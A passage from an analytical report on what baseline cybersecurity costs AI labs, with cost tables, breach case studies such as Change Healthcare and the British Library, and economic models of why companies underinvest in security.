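| 1% | $1.8 million (3) | $9 million (15) | $32 million (53) |
| 5% | $9 million (15) | $45 million (75) | $159 million (265) |
| 10% | $18 million (30) | $90 million (150) | $318 million (530) |

The lowest figure is about what office workers lose to logging in. One access request a week that blocks two hours of work takes up 5% of a 40-hour week, and reaching 10% would require several such obstacles. Losses that large are unlikely to affect every employee. If 40% of the staff are researchers and engineers who lose 10% of their time, and everyone else loses only the 1% from logging in, the average loss is 4.6%.

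If security staff earn the same as everyone else, controls that take up 1% of everyone's working time cost as much as adding 1% of the workforce to the security team. It is therefore worth spending a lot on engineering to make controls faster. An engineer working on this full-time covers their own cost by saving each person 96 seconds a day at the small lab, 19 seconds at the mid-sized lab or about 5 seconds at the large one. Large labs have much more to gain from a good access system, and a small lab should probably buy one or keep its controls simple.

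Researchers' pay may understate the cost of their lost time, because they direct computing that costs more than they do. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware. At that rate, if losing 1% of researchers' time also wasted 1% of that computing, it would cost about $119 million a year on top of the $32 million in pay. But another team's job usually fills an idle slot, so most of the $119 million would not be lost.

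AI agents complicate the figure further. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, so a lot of work can continue while a person waits for an approval. But when an agent has to wait, one slow approver can hold up far more code than before.

### The price of a month's delay

A delayed model costs a lab the sales that it never recovers. Customers who buy a month later than they would have done pay eventually, so the cost of a delay is:

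months of delay × monthly revenue × share of revenue lost for good

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If we assume that a month's delay permanently loses the company 5% of a month's revenue, it would cost about $280 million. The cost would be $56 million at 1% and $560 million at 10%. A six-week delay, the minimum Amodei announced in November, would cost about $390 million at 5%.

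Nobody outside the company can check the 5%, and it could be much too low. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, which is growth of nearly 14% a month. If all of this growth came from new models and a delay pushed it back by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower than without the delay, or roughly $680 million a month, until the company caught up.

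But growth at Anthropic doesn't depend only on new models. The company told investors that customers want more computing than it has. This unmet demand can keep its machines busy with existing models while the next one is late. If rivals pause at the same time, the loss is close to zero because customers have nowhere better to go.

A delay costs a young lab without revenue whatever it spends while it waits. At $600,000 per person per year, a month's payroll is $15 million for 300 people and $75 million for 1,500, plus the rent on any computers that stand idle. Most employees would have other work to do, so the total is an upper limit.

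These delay costs don't belong in every lab's yearly bill, so the central estimate for the baseline excludes them. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 may have had more to do with state attackers than with criminals, and a lab that builds its controls before it needs them may never have to postpone a training run.

### The whole bill, and what moves it most

The central case assumes that security employees make up 7.5% of staff and that each costs $600,000, plus $340,000 for tools and services. It also assumes that security friction takes up 2% of researchers' time, which allows for logins and about one slow access request a month. Finally, it assumes that one-off projects, such as moving secrets into a store or building a guarded interface to the weights, take 5 working years of engineering at the small lab, 15 at the mid-sized lab and 40 at the large lab, with the cost spread over three years.

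| Yearly cost, $ million | 300 people | 1,500 people | 5,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 14 | 68 | 239 |
| Tools and services | 8 | 38 | 135 |
| Friction | 3 | 17 | 59 |
| One-off projects | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 125 | 441 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The large lab's $441 million is about 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses, which ran at $46 billion a year over the first nine months of 2026. It is also about 0.6% of the $69.8 billion the company has committed to pay within twelve months, nearly all of it for computing.

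The cost beyond what each lab would have spent anyway differs more between them. A small lab that would otherwise follow CIS's rule of $5,000 per person would have spent $1.5 million of its $25 million anyway, so nearly the whole bill is extra. A lab of Anthropic's size would have spent about $45 million if it staffed security like an ordinary technology company, or $240 million if it spent the average share of revenue on security, so its extra cost is somewhere between $200 million and $400 million.

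Changing one input at a time shows how much the large lab's total depends on each.

| Input | Low and high values | Total at the low value | Total at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded cost per person | $400,000 and $1 million | $340 million | $640 million |
| Tools and services | $5,000 per employee, and 63% of the security budget | $330 million | $710 million |
| Friction | 1% and 10% | $410 million | $680 million |
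| Security staff share | 5% and 10% | $320 million | $560 million |
| Delay to a new model | None, and one month with 5% of revenue lost | $440 million | $720 million |

Without the high value for tools and services, the cost per person affects the total most, because it determines the cost of security staff, lost working time and one-off projects. Tools and services have the widest range in the table, but their high value wrongly assumes that software prices rise with engineers' pay. The treatment of stock makes the cost per person more uncertain. Counting every employee's stock at Anthropic's average expense, for about $2.5 million a year including cash pay, would bring the total to $1.4 billion. A lab's finance staff can work out the cost per person in an afternoon, because they know what the lab's employees earn.

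Of the inputs managers can change, friction deserves more attention than it usually gets. Raising it from 1% to 10% adds about $265 million to the large lab's annual costs, while doubling the security team and its tools, from 5% to 10% of employees, adds about $245 million. A lab whose security team is too small to answer access requests promptly could easily lose more in researchers' time than it saves in pay.

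Security costs the large lab about $160 million if every input except delay is at its low value, and $1.9 billion if those inputs are all at their high values. Even the higher figure is about 4% of Anthropic's yearly operating expenses. For a 300-person lab, the same inputs give a range of about $9 million to $110 million. A cost of $110 million would threaten that lab's survival, but the figure assumes that the lab matches Anthropic's pay, that security takes up a tenth of everyone's working time, and that software is priced at a level no supplier charges.

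## Case reports of breaches at organizations that could and could not afford the basics

A company can afford a security control and still not have it. Reports on past breaches help explain why, because regulators, legislators and sometimes the victims have described what was missing. Five questions make the cases easier to compare: which basic control was missing, what it would have cost, whether the organization could afford it, who knew about the gap, and what changed afterwards. Most of the detailed reports concern organizations outside AI, but AI labs need the same controls.

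### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, a very large health insurer, bought it in late 2022. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the US Senate that criminals used compromised login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a portal for remote access to Change's desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor login, which adds a second step after the password. Nine days later the intruders encrypted Change's systems, and Witty decided to pay a ransom.

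The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, including $2.2 billion for the direct response, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. The company's final count of people affected was about 192.7 million, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

Any price for the missing control is a guess. After the attack, UnitedHealth sent around 11,000 clean devices to Change's employees and contractors. If 11,000 people had each received two hardware keys at $50 apiece, and ten engineers at $300,000 a year had spent a year connecting old systems to them, the total would have been about $4 million. That would have been worth paying if it lowered the chance of this one attack by about one in 750.

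UnitedHealth could certainly afford basic security. UnitedHealth Group (2025) reported revenue of $400.3 billion and operating cash flow of $24.2 billion for 2024, the year of the attack. UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* puts its security programme at more than 1,300 people and about $300 million a year. That is only 0.07% of revenue, far below the IANS average, but an insurer pays out most of its revenue for medical care, so cash flow is a better measure of what it could afford. Doubling the programme would have cost a little over 1% of operating cash flow.

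It is much less clear who knew that the server lacked multi-factor login. UnitedHealth's policy required it on systems that face the internet, and the company described the server as an old one that its team was still bringing up to standard. Witty gave a House committee a somewhat different account, saying that some older technologies might have other security controls to compensate, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden published by the Senate Finance Committee (2024). Wyden took this to mean that UnitedHealth had waived its own rule for old servers. When another senator asked why the fix was taking so long, Witty said the company was still trying to find out (Report on Patient Privacy, 2024). In October 2024, Wyden (2024) was still asking whether auditors had ever reviewed the server.

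Change knew what multi-factor login was for. Its experts had recommended it to the rest of the health industry in articles published in 2022, as Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reported.

The server was most likely waiting in a queue of upgrades that nobody had sorted by exposure. A remote login that anyone on the internet can reach should be near the front of that queue, but this one was still unprotected more than a year after the purchase. That would be a failure to prioritize, though not necessarily a conscious decision to accept the risk. Wyden blamed the leadership more directly in a letter asking two agencies to investigate. He alleged that UnitedHealth's security chief had never held a full-time security job before his promotion in 2023, and that no board member had meaningful expertise in security.

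Change had other security gaps besides the missing login step. The intruders copied data from 17 to 20 February without UnitedHealth noticing, and they took over the server that managed Change's accounts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the main and backup systems were not isolated from each other, so the attack hit both. Good monitoring or separate backups would have made the break-in much less expensive.

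After the attack, money and people arrived almost at once. Experts from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon and several security firms were on their way to Change's command centre the same afternoon, and Witty said they rebuilt in weeks what would normally have taken many months. UnitedHealth also made the security firm Mandiant a permanent adviser to the board committee that oversees security. But according to Wyden, the company did not have multi-factor login everywhere until the day of the Senate hearing, ten weeks after the attack. In later written answers, UnitedHealth was still promising to work towards broad deployment.

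State lawsuits may eventually show who knew what. Iowa sued Change in March 2026 (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Change Healthcare*, 2026). Four months earlier, a court had allowed a similar case by Nebraska to proceed (Nebraska Attorney General, *Court Allows Attorney General Hilgers’ Case Against Change Healthcare to Proceed*, 2025). UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that Nebraska's case had no merit.

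### Microsoft

In 2023, attackers working for the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online service and read the e-mails of senior US officials. Claims Journal (2024) reported that they reached 22 organizations. A baseline designed to resist criminals is not guaranteed to stop an attack like this, so the case is mainly useful for what investigators learned about Microsoft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and blamed "the cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). One error was in secrets management. Companies should regularly replace their signing keys, the secrets their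 systems use to prove that a login is genuine, but Microsoft had left one from 2016 active in 2023, as TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reported.

Replacing a key is a small job if the software that relies on it can accept a new one automatically, but can be a large one if it can't. Microsoft could afford it in either case. The Board described a choice of priorities, finding that the company's culture had "deprioritized" both investment in security and careful risk management. It is less clear whether senior managers knew about this particular key or only about the general neglect.

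Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, between the intrusion and the Board's report, and expanded it in May 2024, after the report. In September 2024, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) said the company had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. The April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), described the same effort as 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

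The equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for eleven months is about 31,000 working years, or roughly $9 billion at an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year. Five people who each spend a fifth of their time on security count as one engineer, so the figure doesn't mean that 34,000 people changed jobs. Microsoft was probably repeating an old total in April 2025, because eleven months is about the time from the launch to the first progress report. The website behind Windows Mode's *Microsoft's Secure Future* later gave 35,000, which is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

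The figure is too broad to estimate what any one control requires. It covers six areas of work, including some on products for customers, and Microsoft has far more old software than any AI lab. But it shows that Microsoft could find the engineers once its leaders wanted them. Anthropic did the same on a much smaller scale when it moved product engineers in 2026.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative was the largest security effort in history, because the company had not halted development of its main software, as it did for a security drive 22 years earlier. Whether a company halts development is a reasonable but incomplete test of how much it will give up for security. If Microsoft could do the work without stopping its other projects, that would be good news for a lab worried about losing speed.

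In *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*, Chambers reports that Microsoft claimed progress in every area in November 2025, including staff training and secure default settings in its cloud service. Windows Mode listed more than 50 new ways of detecting intruders and $17 million in awards for people who reported flaws. This activity doesn't measure how much harder Microsoft has become to break into. The age of its oldest active signing key would be more informative, at least for the 2023 failure.

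### The British Library

The British Library, the UK's national library, seems at first to have been unable to afford basic security. In October 2023 the criminal group Rhysida copied about 600 gigabytes of its files, encrypted or destroyed many of its servers, and published the data after receiving no ransom. The Library wrote an unusually frank review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024).

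The missing control was again multi-factor login. In 2020 the British Library introduced it for e-mail and other cloud services but left it off its own servers for reasons of "practicality, cost and impact on ongoing Library programmes". One of those servers, installed in February 2020, gave outside contractors and IT administrators remote access. Investigators first detected the intruders there, but the damage was too severe for them to be certain how the group got in. *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor login.

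Library staff raised the gap as a risk in 2020. The Library thought it had compensated by tightening the server's settings and routinely testing its security, but it now concedes that it perhaps underestimated the possible consequences. In late 2022 an internal group also warned that managing access for so many contractors was becoming complicated. The Library planned a review for 2024 but was attacked before it took place.

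The Library's ability to pay is less clear than UnitedHealth's. It did not publish the price of extending multi-factor login, and old software would have made the job difficult. Since 2013 the Library had been using up core funds on a legal duty to collect digital publications, so it had kept some old systems longer than it intended. In 2022 it lost its certification under a government-backed security standard because some of those systems could not meet the new rules.

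But the Library had money. Its board had set aside funds for secure infrastructure before the attack, staff rebuilt the systems on equipment it had already bought, and by March 2024 it had not asked the government for more money. Recovery later ran past its planned end in July 2025 and cost at least £7 million, according to *Key resilience lessons* by Databarracks, which sells recovery services.

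The Library's shortage of people seems more serious. Its technology department was overstretched and partly unstaffed, and it relied on contractors partly because it lacked staff and skills of its own. The Library expects trouble hiring security and cloud engineers unless it reconsiders their pay. More staff might well have helped the Library most, although low pay is itself partly due to a shortage of money.

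The attack shows how thin staffing can put an organization at risk. At 01:15 on 26 October, an automatic alert reached the IT security manager, who extended a block on the suspicious activity, scanned for flaws and watched the logs. The infrastructure team took over at 07:00, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. Two nights later, at 01:30 on a Saturday, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. The Library discovered the attack at 07:35, when a staff member couldn't log in. A round-the-clock watch needs five people, who would cost £350,000 a year at an assumed £70,000 each, so £7 million would pay for 20 years of it. The Library might not have been able to hire five people at that salary, but it could have looked for an outside service.

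A commentary published by LSE (2024) blames senior management instead, and says that libraries undervalue technical skills. The Library's own account partly supports this. Managers escalated the large risks properly but were worse at seeing how many small ones they had accepted. They also seem to have treated multi-factor login as all or nothing for internal systems. Protecting only the server that let outsiders in would have been a smaller project and might have been possible in 2020.

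After the attack, the Library set up an 18-month programme to replace its infrastructure, with multi-factor login, tighter control of contractors' access and a network divided into separate parts. It said the disruption allowed it to fix structural problems "in ways that would previously have been too disruptive to countenance". So the fixes had been held back partly by the disruption they would cause, which mattered less once the attack had stopped everyone's work. A lab can make such changes with less disruption when work has already paused, for example during a move to a new cluster.

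### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

The best-known early breach at a frontier lab happened at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing anonymous sources.

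OpenAI had not told the FBI either. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*.

The published accounts do not identify the missing control, so its cost is also unknown. They suggest that one person was enough to breach the forum. On RAND's scale, one person working alone corresponds to the two lowest classes of attacker, so the forum may have fallen short of even SL2. However, OpenAI reached its view of the hacker without asking the FBI to investigate, and a lone intruder can be very capable.

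After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, Fortune (2024) reported. He later left the company and alleged that it had fired him for political reasons. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?*.

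The two sides were partly talking about different attackers. Aschenbrenner was worried about states, and a company can meet a baseline against criminals while falling short against states. OpenAI's answer addressed why he left, so it doesn't settle whether he was right about the controls. His memo shows that the board had heard a warning from inside, so it would be hard to blame later gaps on ignorance. But it doesn't show how many other warnings the board received or what the board spent in response.

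### Leaked credentials and a misconfigured test

More recent incidents at AI developers involved equally ordinary gaps. Credentials that expire within hours and a store of checked packages would probably have helped in the software-package attack that reached Mistral and OpenAI in May 2026. A lab the size of OpenAI can afford both, though researchers who need an unchecked package would face some delay. Because the attack was so widespread, it is weak evidence that either company was unusually careless.

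Anthropic's test environment with an unintended internet connection is a purer case of misconfiguration. The company had chosen the right control and lacked only a check that the setting matched its instruction. An engineer might need a day to write an automatic test that tries to reach an outside website and stops the experiment if it connects. A bigger budget or team would not have guaranteed that somebody thought of writing one. The case concerns containment, but the same kind of mistake can leave a server with model weights open to the internet.

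### Limits of breach reports as evidence

These cases probably make basic controls look cheaper and more decisive than they are, partly because they include only organizations that were breached. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have an unprotected remote login, and that criminals break into 2% of those companies in a year and 1% of the others. There will be 13 breaches, and investigators will find the gap in six of them. Anyone who reads only the breach reports will see an unprotected login in almost half the cases, but will miss the 294 companies that had the same gap and were not breached.

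Well-documented breaches also tend to involve large organizations, which usually have money. Even the British Library turned out to have funds set aside. A breach that disrupts pharmacies across a country leads to a Senate hearing, and one that exposes senior officials' e-mail leads to a federal review, but a small company that closes after an attack rarely gets an inquiry. The documented cases will therefore suggest that organizations could have paid for the basics, even if most victims could not.

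Private companies can also keep breaches quiet. OpenAI's staff knew about the forum breach about 15 months before the public did, and nobody outside the labs knows how many similar incidents remain undisclosed.

A company that knows of 200 security gaps, each of which would cost $100,000 to close, faces a bill of $20 million, but after a breach everyone talks about the one $100,000 fix it didn't make. The British Library wrote that with hindsight it would have prioritized many things differently. It is fairer to judge an organization by whether a reasonable person would have put the gap near the top of the list beforehand. A reasonable person probably would have done so for a remote login without a second step, since UnitedHealth's own policy already required one. This is less obvious for the unusual traffic at the Library, which the team investigated without finding anything.

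Answers about who knew deserve the most caution. UnitedHealth is defending lawsuits, which gives it reason to say little, and Wyden was arguing for punishment. The Library was writing about itself, but its review is the most trustworthy of these accounts because it volunteered unflattering facts.

The price of a licence is a poor guide to what a security control costs at an old organization, because someone also has to find every system, test whether it still works with the new login, fix what breaks and help the people who get locked out. The following example assumes licences at $10 per person per month, 20 hours of work per system and $300 per hour of an engineer's time.

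| | Young lab | Old company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 10,000 |
| Systems to convert | 50 | 5,000 |
| Licences for a year | $36,000 | $1.2 million |
| Engineering hours | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of the engineering | $300,000 | $30 million |

The old company needs 50 person-years of engineering, and licences make up only 4% of its first-year cost. This makes the delays at Change and the British Library easier to understand, although both could have started with the few systems that outsiders could reach.

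The young lab can convert all its systems in half a working year. If the number of systems doubles every year, the same project will be four times as large in two years. Buying a start-up is riskier still, because the lab also gets the start-up's forgotten servers. The lab can limit that risk by shutting off the start-up's remote logins on the day of the purchase and reopening each one only when it has multi-factor login.

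## Economic models and expert arguments about why companies underinvest

A company that lacks a cheap control may have overlooked it or decided it was worth less than it cost. Economists have a simple model of that decision, which gives the amount a company should spend if it counts only its own losses. That amount can be too low once other people's losses are counted, and competition can push actual spending lower still.

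### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that is deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has five variables:

- t is the probability that somebody attacks.
- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
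- λ is the money the company loses if the attack succeeds.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. The company chooses z to maximize its net benefit:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The model assumes diminishing returns, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, gives an example with information worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach. The first $1 million of spending saves $10 million of expected loss, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million, while a fifth would save less than it costs.

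Gordon and Loeb then worked out the best spending for two classes of breach function, where α and β measure how productive the spending is:

- S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β
- S = v^(αz + 1)

In both classes, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often much less. With β = 1 in the first class, for instance, it never exceeds 25%.

Suppose a lab faces a 2% yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $10 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million a year, so it should spend at most about $74 million on security. The best amount depends on how well security works. In the second class, the remaining risk halves each time the lab spends a fixed sum. The table below shows how the best amount changes with that sum.

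| Spending that halves the remaining risk | Best yearly spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $38 million | $14 million |
| $25 million | $62 million | $36 million |
| $51 million | $74 million | $74 million |
| $100 million | $47 million | $144 million |
| $150 million | Nothing | $200 million |

A lab spends the most on security at intermediate prices. If security is cheap, the lab soon has little risk left to remove, and if it is very expensive, most of it isn't worth buying. Even at peak spending, the lab rationally accepts more than a third of the original risk.

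A ceiling of $74 million is far below the $441 million estimated for a lab of Anthropic's size. But the model covers only spending beyond what the company already does, and for such a lab that additional spending was $200–400 million. Under the 37% rule, that much is justified only if the expected loss is at least $540 million to $1.1 billion a year. If the chance of theft is 2%, the theft would have to cost $27–54 billion. This is conceivable for a company worth about $2 trillion, since $54 billion is less than 3% of its value. The same programme also protects customer data and guards against extortion, so the whole expense doesn't have to be justified by protecting the weights. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they had not modelled investments that each protect several sets of information.

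### Counterexamples to the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case in which a company can remove a threat entirely by spending a certain amount, b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero above it

As k approaches 2, the optimal spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. Willemson adjusted the function slightly so that it met all of the original assumptions, and the optimal spending still exceeded 37%. He then dropped a technical smoothness requirement on the curve, which let k approach 1 and the optimal spending approach 100%. In the limiting case, every dollar removes the same amount of risk, so if $190 million would remove an expected loss of $200 million, the company should spend all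 $190 million.

Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples and, as Willemson describes, departed further from the original model. One of Hausken's functions is S-shaped, so early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and returns diminish only after that. A company facing such a curve should spend either nothing or a substantial amount.

Protection may rise with a lab's baseline spending along an S-shaped curve, rather than with steadily diminishing returns. RAND warned that strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so a lab that has bought half the controls may have much less than half the protection. Round-the-clock monitoring also needs at least five people. Gordon and Loeb assumed no such fixed costs, but noted that a fixed cost raises the best level of spending by the amount of that cost. If a small lab has an expected loss of $10 million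 and must spend $3 million on round-the-clock monitoring, their ceiling on spending rises from 37% of the expected loss to 67%.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that later mathematical work by Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule beyond the original two formulas to many other functions. But Willemson's more damaging objection is that nobody has shown that the functions match how real breaches respond to spending. Until somebody measures that for a lab, the 37% figure is a useful warning against spending the full value of what is at risk, but a poor basis for a budget.

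### Why the chance and cost of stolen weights are hard to estimate

The model also requires a yearly probability of theft, and there is almost no record from which to calculate one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. Suppose that ten labs had each held valuable weights for three years by then. The chance of no thefts in those 30 lab-years would be 97% if the yearly risk per lab were 0.1%, 55% if it were 2%, and about 4% if it were 10%. The absence of confirmed thefts therefore makes 10% unlikely but barely helps to choose between 0.1% and 2%, although the ceiling is $3.7 million at 0.1% and $74 million at 2%. Undetected or undisclosed thefts would make the record even less informative.

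The past may also be a poor guide, because attacks come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, replaced the single attack in the original model with a stream of attacks, each of which temporarily makes further attacks more likely. With the values they used for one illustration, this clustering raises the long-run average from 27 to 67.5 attacks per period. Protection in their model also wears out as technology ages, so a company has to keep spending to maintain it. They found that a company does better if it adjusts its spending as attacks arrive than if it fixes the amount in advance. The software-package campaign of 2026, which reached Mistral and OpenAI among hundreds of others, fits the pattern of clustered attacks.

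The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. A thief who only wants a ransom does limited damage, but a competitor who buys the stolen model might take customers from the lab for years. The weights also lose value each time the lab releases a better model. For Anthropic, $10 billion was less than two months' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it could be too low for a theft that seriously hurt the business. It could also be too high for one that only embarrassed the company. Callegaro and colleagues had to make a simplifying assumption about losses partly because too little data on them is public.

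Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because they assumed a company that considers only its average loss. A company that a theft could ruin should spend more on security than the average loss suggests, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected damage.

### Harm to people outside the company

The analysis so far counts only the company's own losses, but if criminals use a stolen AI model to defraud people or attack hospitals, the victims suffer much of the harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarizes a 2015 extension of the Gordon-Loeb model, by Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, that adds this outside harm to the company's private loss. The best level of spending for society depends on that total, but the best level for the company still depends only on its private loss.

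If the lab has an expected loss of $200 million and each $51 million of security spending halves the remaining risk, its best choice is to spend $74 million. If outsiders stand to lose three times as much as the lab, the total expected loss is $800 million and the best amount for society is about $176 million. The additional $102 million would reduce total expected losses by $221 million, but only $55 million of that reduction would go to the lab. Rejecting the extra spending would therefore be in the lab's financial interest but leave society worse off.

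The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this "rational underinvestment". Better information doesn't fix it, because the company hasn't miscalculated. Lawsuits can, if they make the company pay for the harm. Farrow and Szanton's *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016) examined legal cases to see how far they do so. Patients whose records leak from an insurer know whom to sue, but the victim of a fraud committed with a stolen model might never learn which model was used.

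Bankruptcy also limits what a lab can lose. A lab worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage its stolen model does. At a 2% chance of theft, its expected loss is at most $20 million and its spending ceiling is $7.4 million, less than a third of the $25 million estimated for a lab of 300 people. A small lab that trains a dangerous model therefore has an especially weak private incentive to protect it.

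Companies also affect one another's security. In a separate study, Hausken (2006) modelled two firms where an attack on one also hurts the other. The more the firms depend on each other, the less each spends on security, because each relies on the other's defences. Both end up with lower profits, and the attacker gains. AI labs depend on each other in this way when they use the same software packages or cloud providers. A lab that pays to check a popular package also protects its rivals, so each lab has an incentive to leave the checking to others.

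### Competition between labs

A lab would underspend on security even if it had no competitors, because some of the harm falls on outsiders. Competition adds another cost, because a control that slows one lab but not its rivals can lose that lab customers. Suppose a control would save each of two labs $300 million in expected losses and cost each $200 million in money and working time. A lab that adopts the control alone also loses $250 million in sales to its faster rival. Each lab would therefore gain $100 million if both adopted the control, but a lab that adopted it alone would lose $150 million.

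| | Rival adopts it | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts it | Gains $100 million | Loses $150 million |
| Lab does not | Gains $250 million | No change |

The lab is better off without the control whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither adopts it, although both would gain $100 million if both did. Leaders who refuse the control are making a reasoned response to the race, even though they may look careless.

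The argument's supporters seldom mention that competition explains why a lab lacks a control only if the control would slow the lab enough to matter. If the lab would lose only $50 million in sales, it should adopt the control whatever its rival does, because the control is worth $100 million more than it costs. Competition also can't explain why a lab lacks hardware keys, which saved Google's employees time.

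The harm from slower research depends on how close a lab's rivals are. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead in the main area of competition. A lab with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if security slowed it by 50%, in two and a half years at 10%, and in more than twelve years at 2%. These figures probably overstate the effect of lost working time, since progress also depends on computing, which keeps running while a researcher waits for an approval. Brundage also worries that irritated researchers will join a competitor. A lab could lose more from a few such departures than from all the time its staff spend logging in.

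The labs' safety policies show that they consider rivals when they set safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, collected the clauses about this from the 2025 versions. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but promised to stay more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent measures, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. These clauses make the labs' commitments conditional, but they don't show that any lab has weakened its security.

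Labs could escape the race by agreeing to slow down equally, but they would have to trust each other. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily demonstrate how secure it is, so each will reasonably suspect the others of skimping on security. A shared standard with outside inspections would help. For baseline controls, inspectors could check fairly simple things, such as whether every remote login requires a hardware key.

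### Aschenbrenner on labs that put speed first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent OpenAI's board a memo after the forum breach, made a much broader accusation in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, writing that when labs face hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail". He described a tragedy of the commons in which each lab protects its own position by avoiding security measures that would slow it by 10%, and together the labs leave the country exposed. He argued that American labs would be better off keeping their secrets and working at 90% of their speed.

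That argument concerns the Chinese state. He thought only a government could provide the defences he wanted against it, which include data centres cut off from all outside networks and researchers working in guarded rooms. A lab that declines to build all of them may still be well protected against criminals.

Aschenbrenner also wrote in the essay that most leading American labs had rejected even basic security measures if these had any cost or required them to put security first. He thought the labs could easily adopt the practices of secretive hedge funds or match the protection Google gives customer data. He also thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. If he was right, neither money nor technical difficulty was keeping the labs from adopting basic security.

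His evidence doesn't fully support such strong claims. He had worked at OpenAI and presumably saw some of these decisions, but he doesn't list the measures that labs refused or what they would have cost. He also claimed that labs could barely keep out amateurs. A year later Thiergart guessed that most were moving from SL2 to SL3, so either labs had improved quickly or the earlier claim was exaggerated. Anthropic had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles in May 2025, which is also hard to reconcile with a refusal to bear any cost, though it doesn't show what other labs were doing in 2024.

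His comparison with trading firms is more persuasive than he makes it. He reports hearing that an hour's conversation could give away enough to destroy such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. A trading firm soon bears nearly all the loss from a leak, while a lab bears only part of the harm, perhaps years later. This suggests that labs could protect their secrets better but might choose not to because they have less to lose.

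### Brundage on protecting weights at a bearable cost

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the main drawback of security is lost speed, but he judges the companies less harshly. He believes they are gradually adding controls and doing as much as they think they can manage. He expected this to be inadequate against sophisticated states. He treats ordinary security against other attackers as something labs must have in any case.

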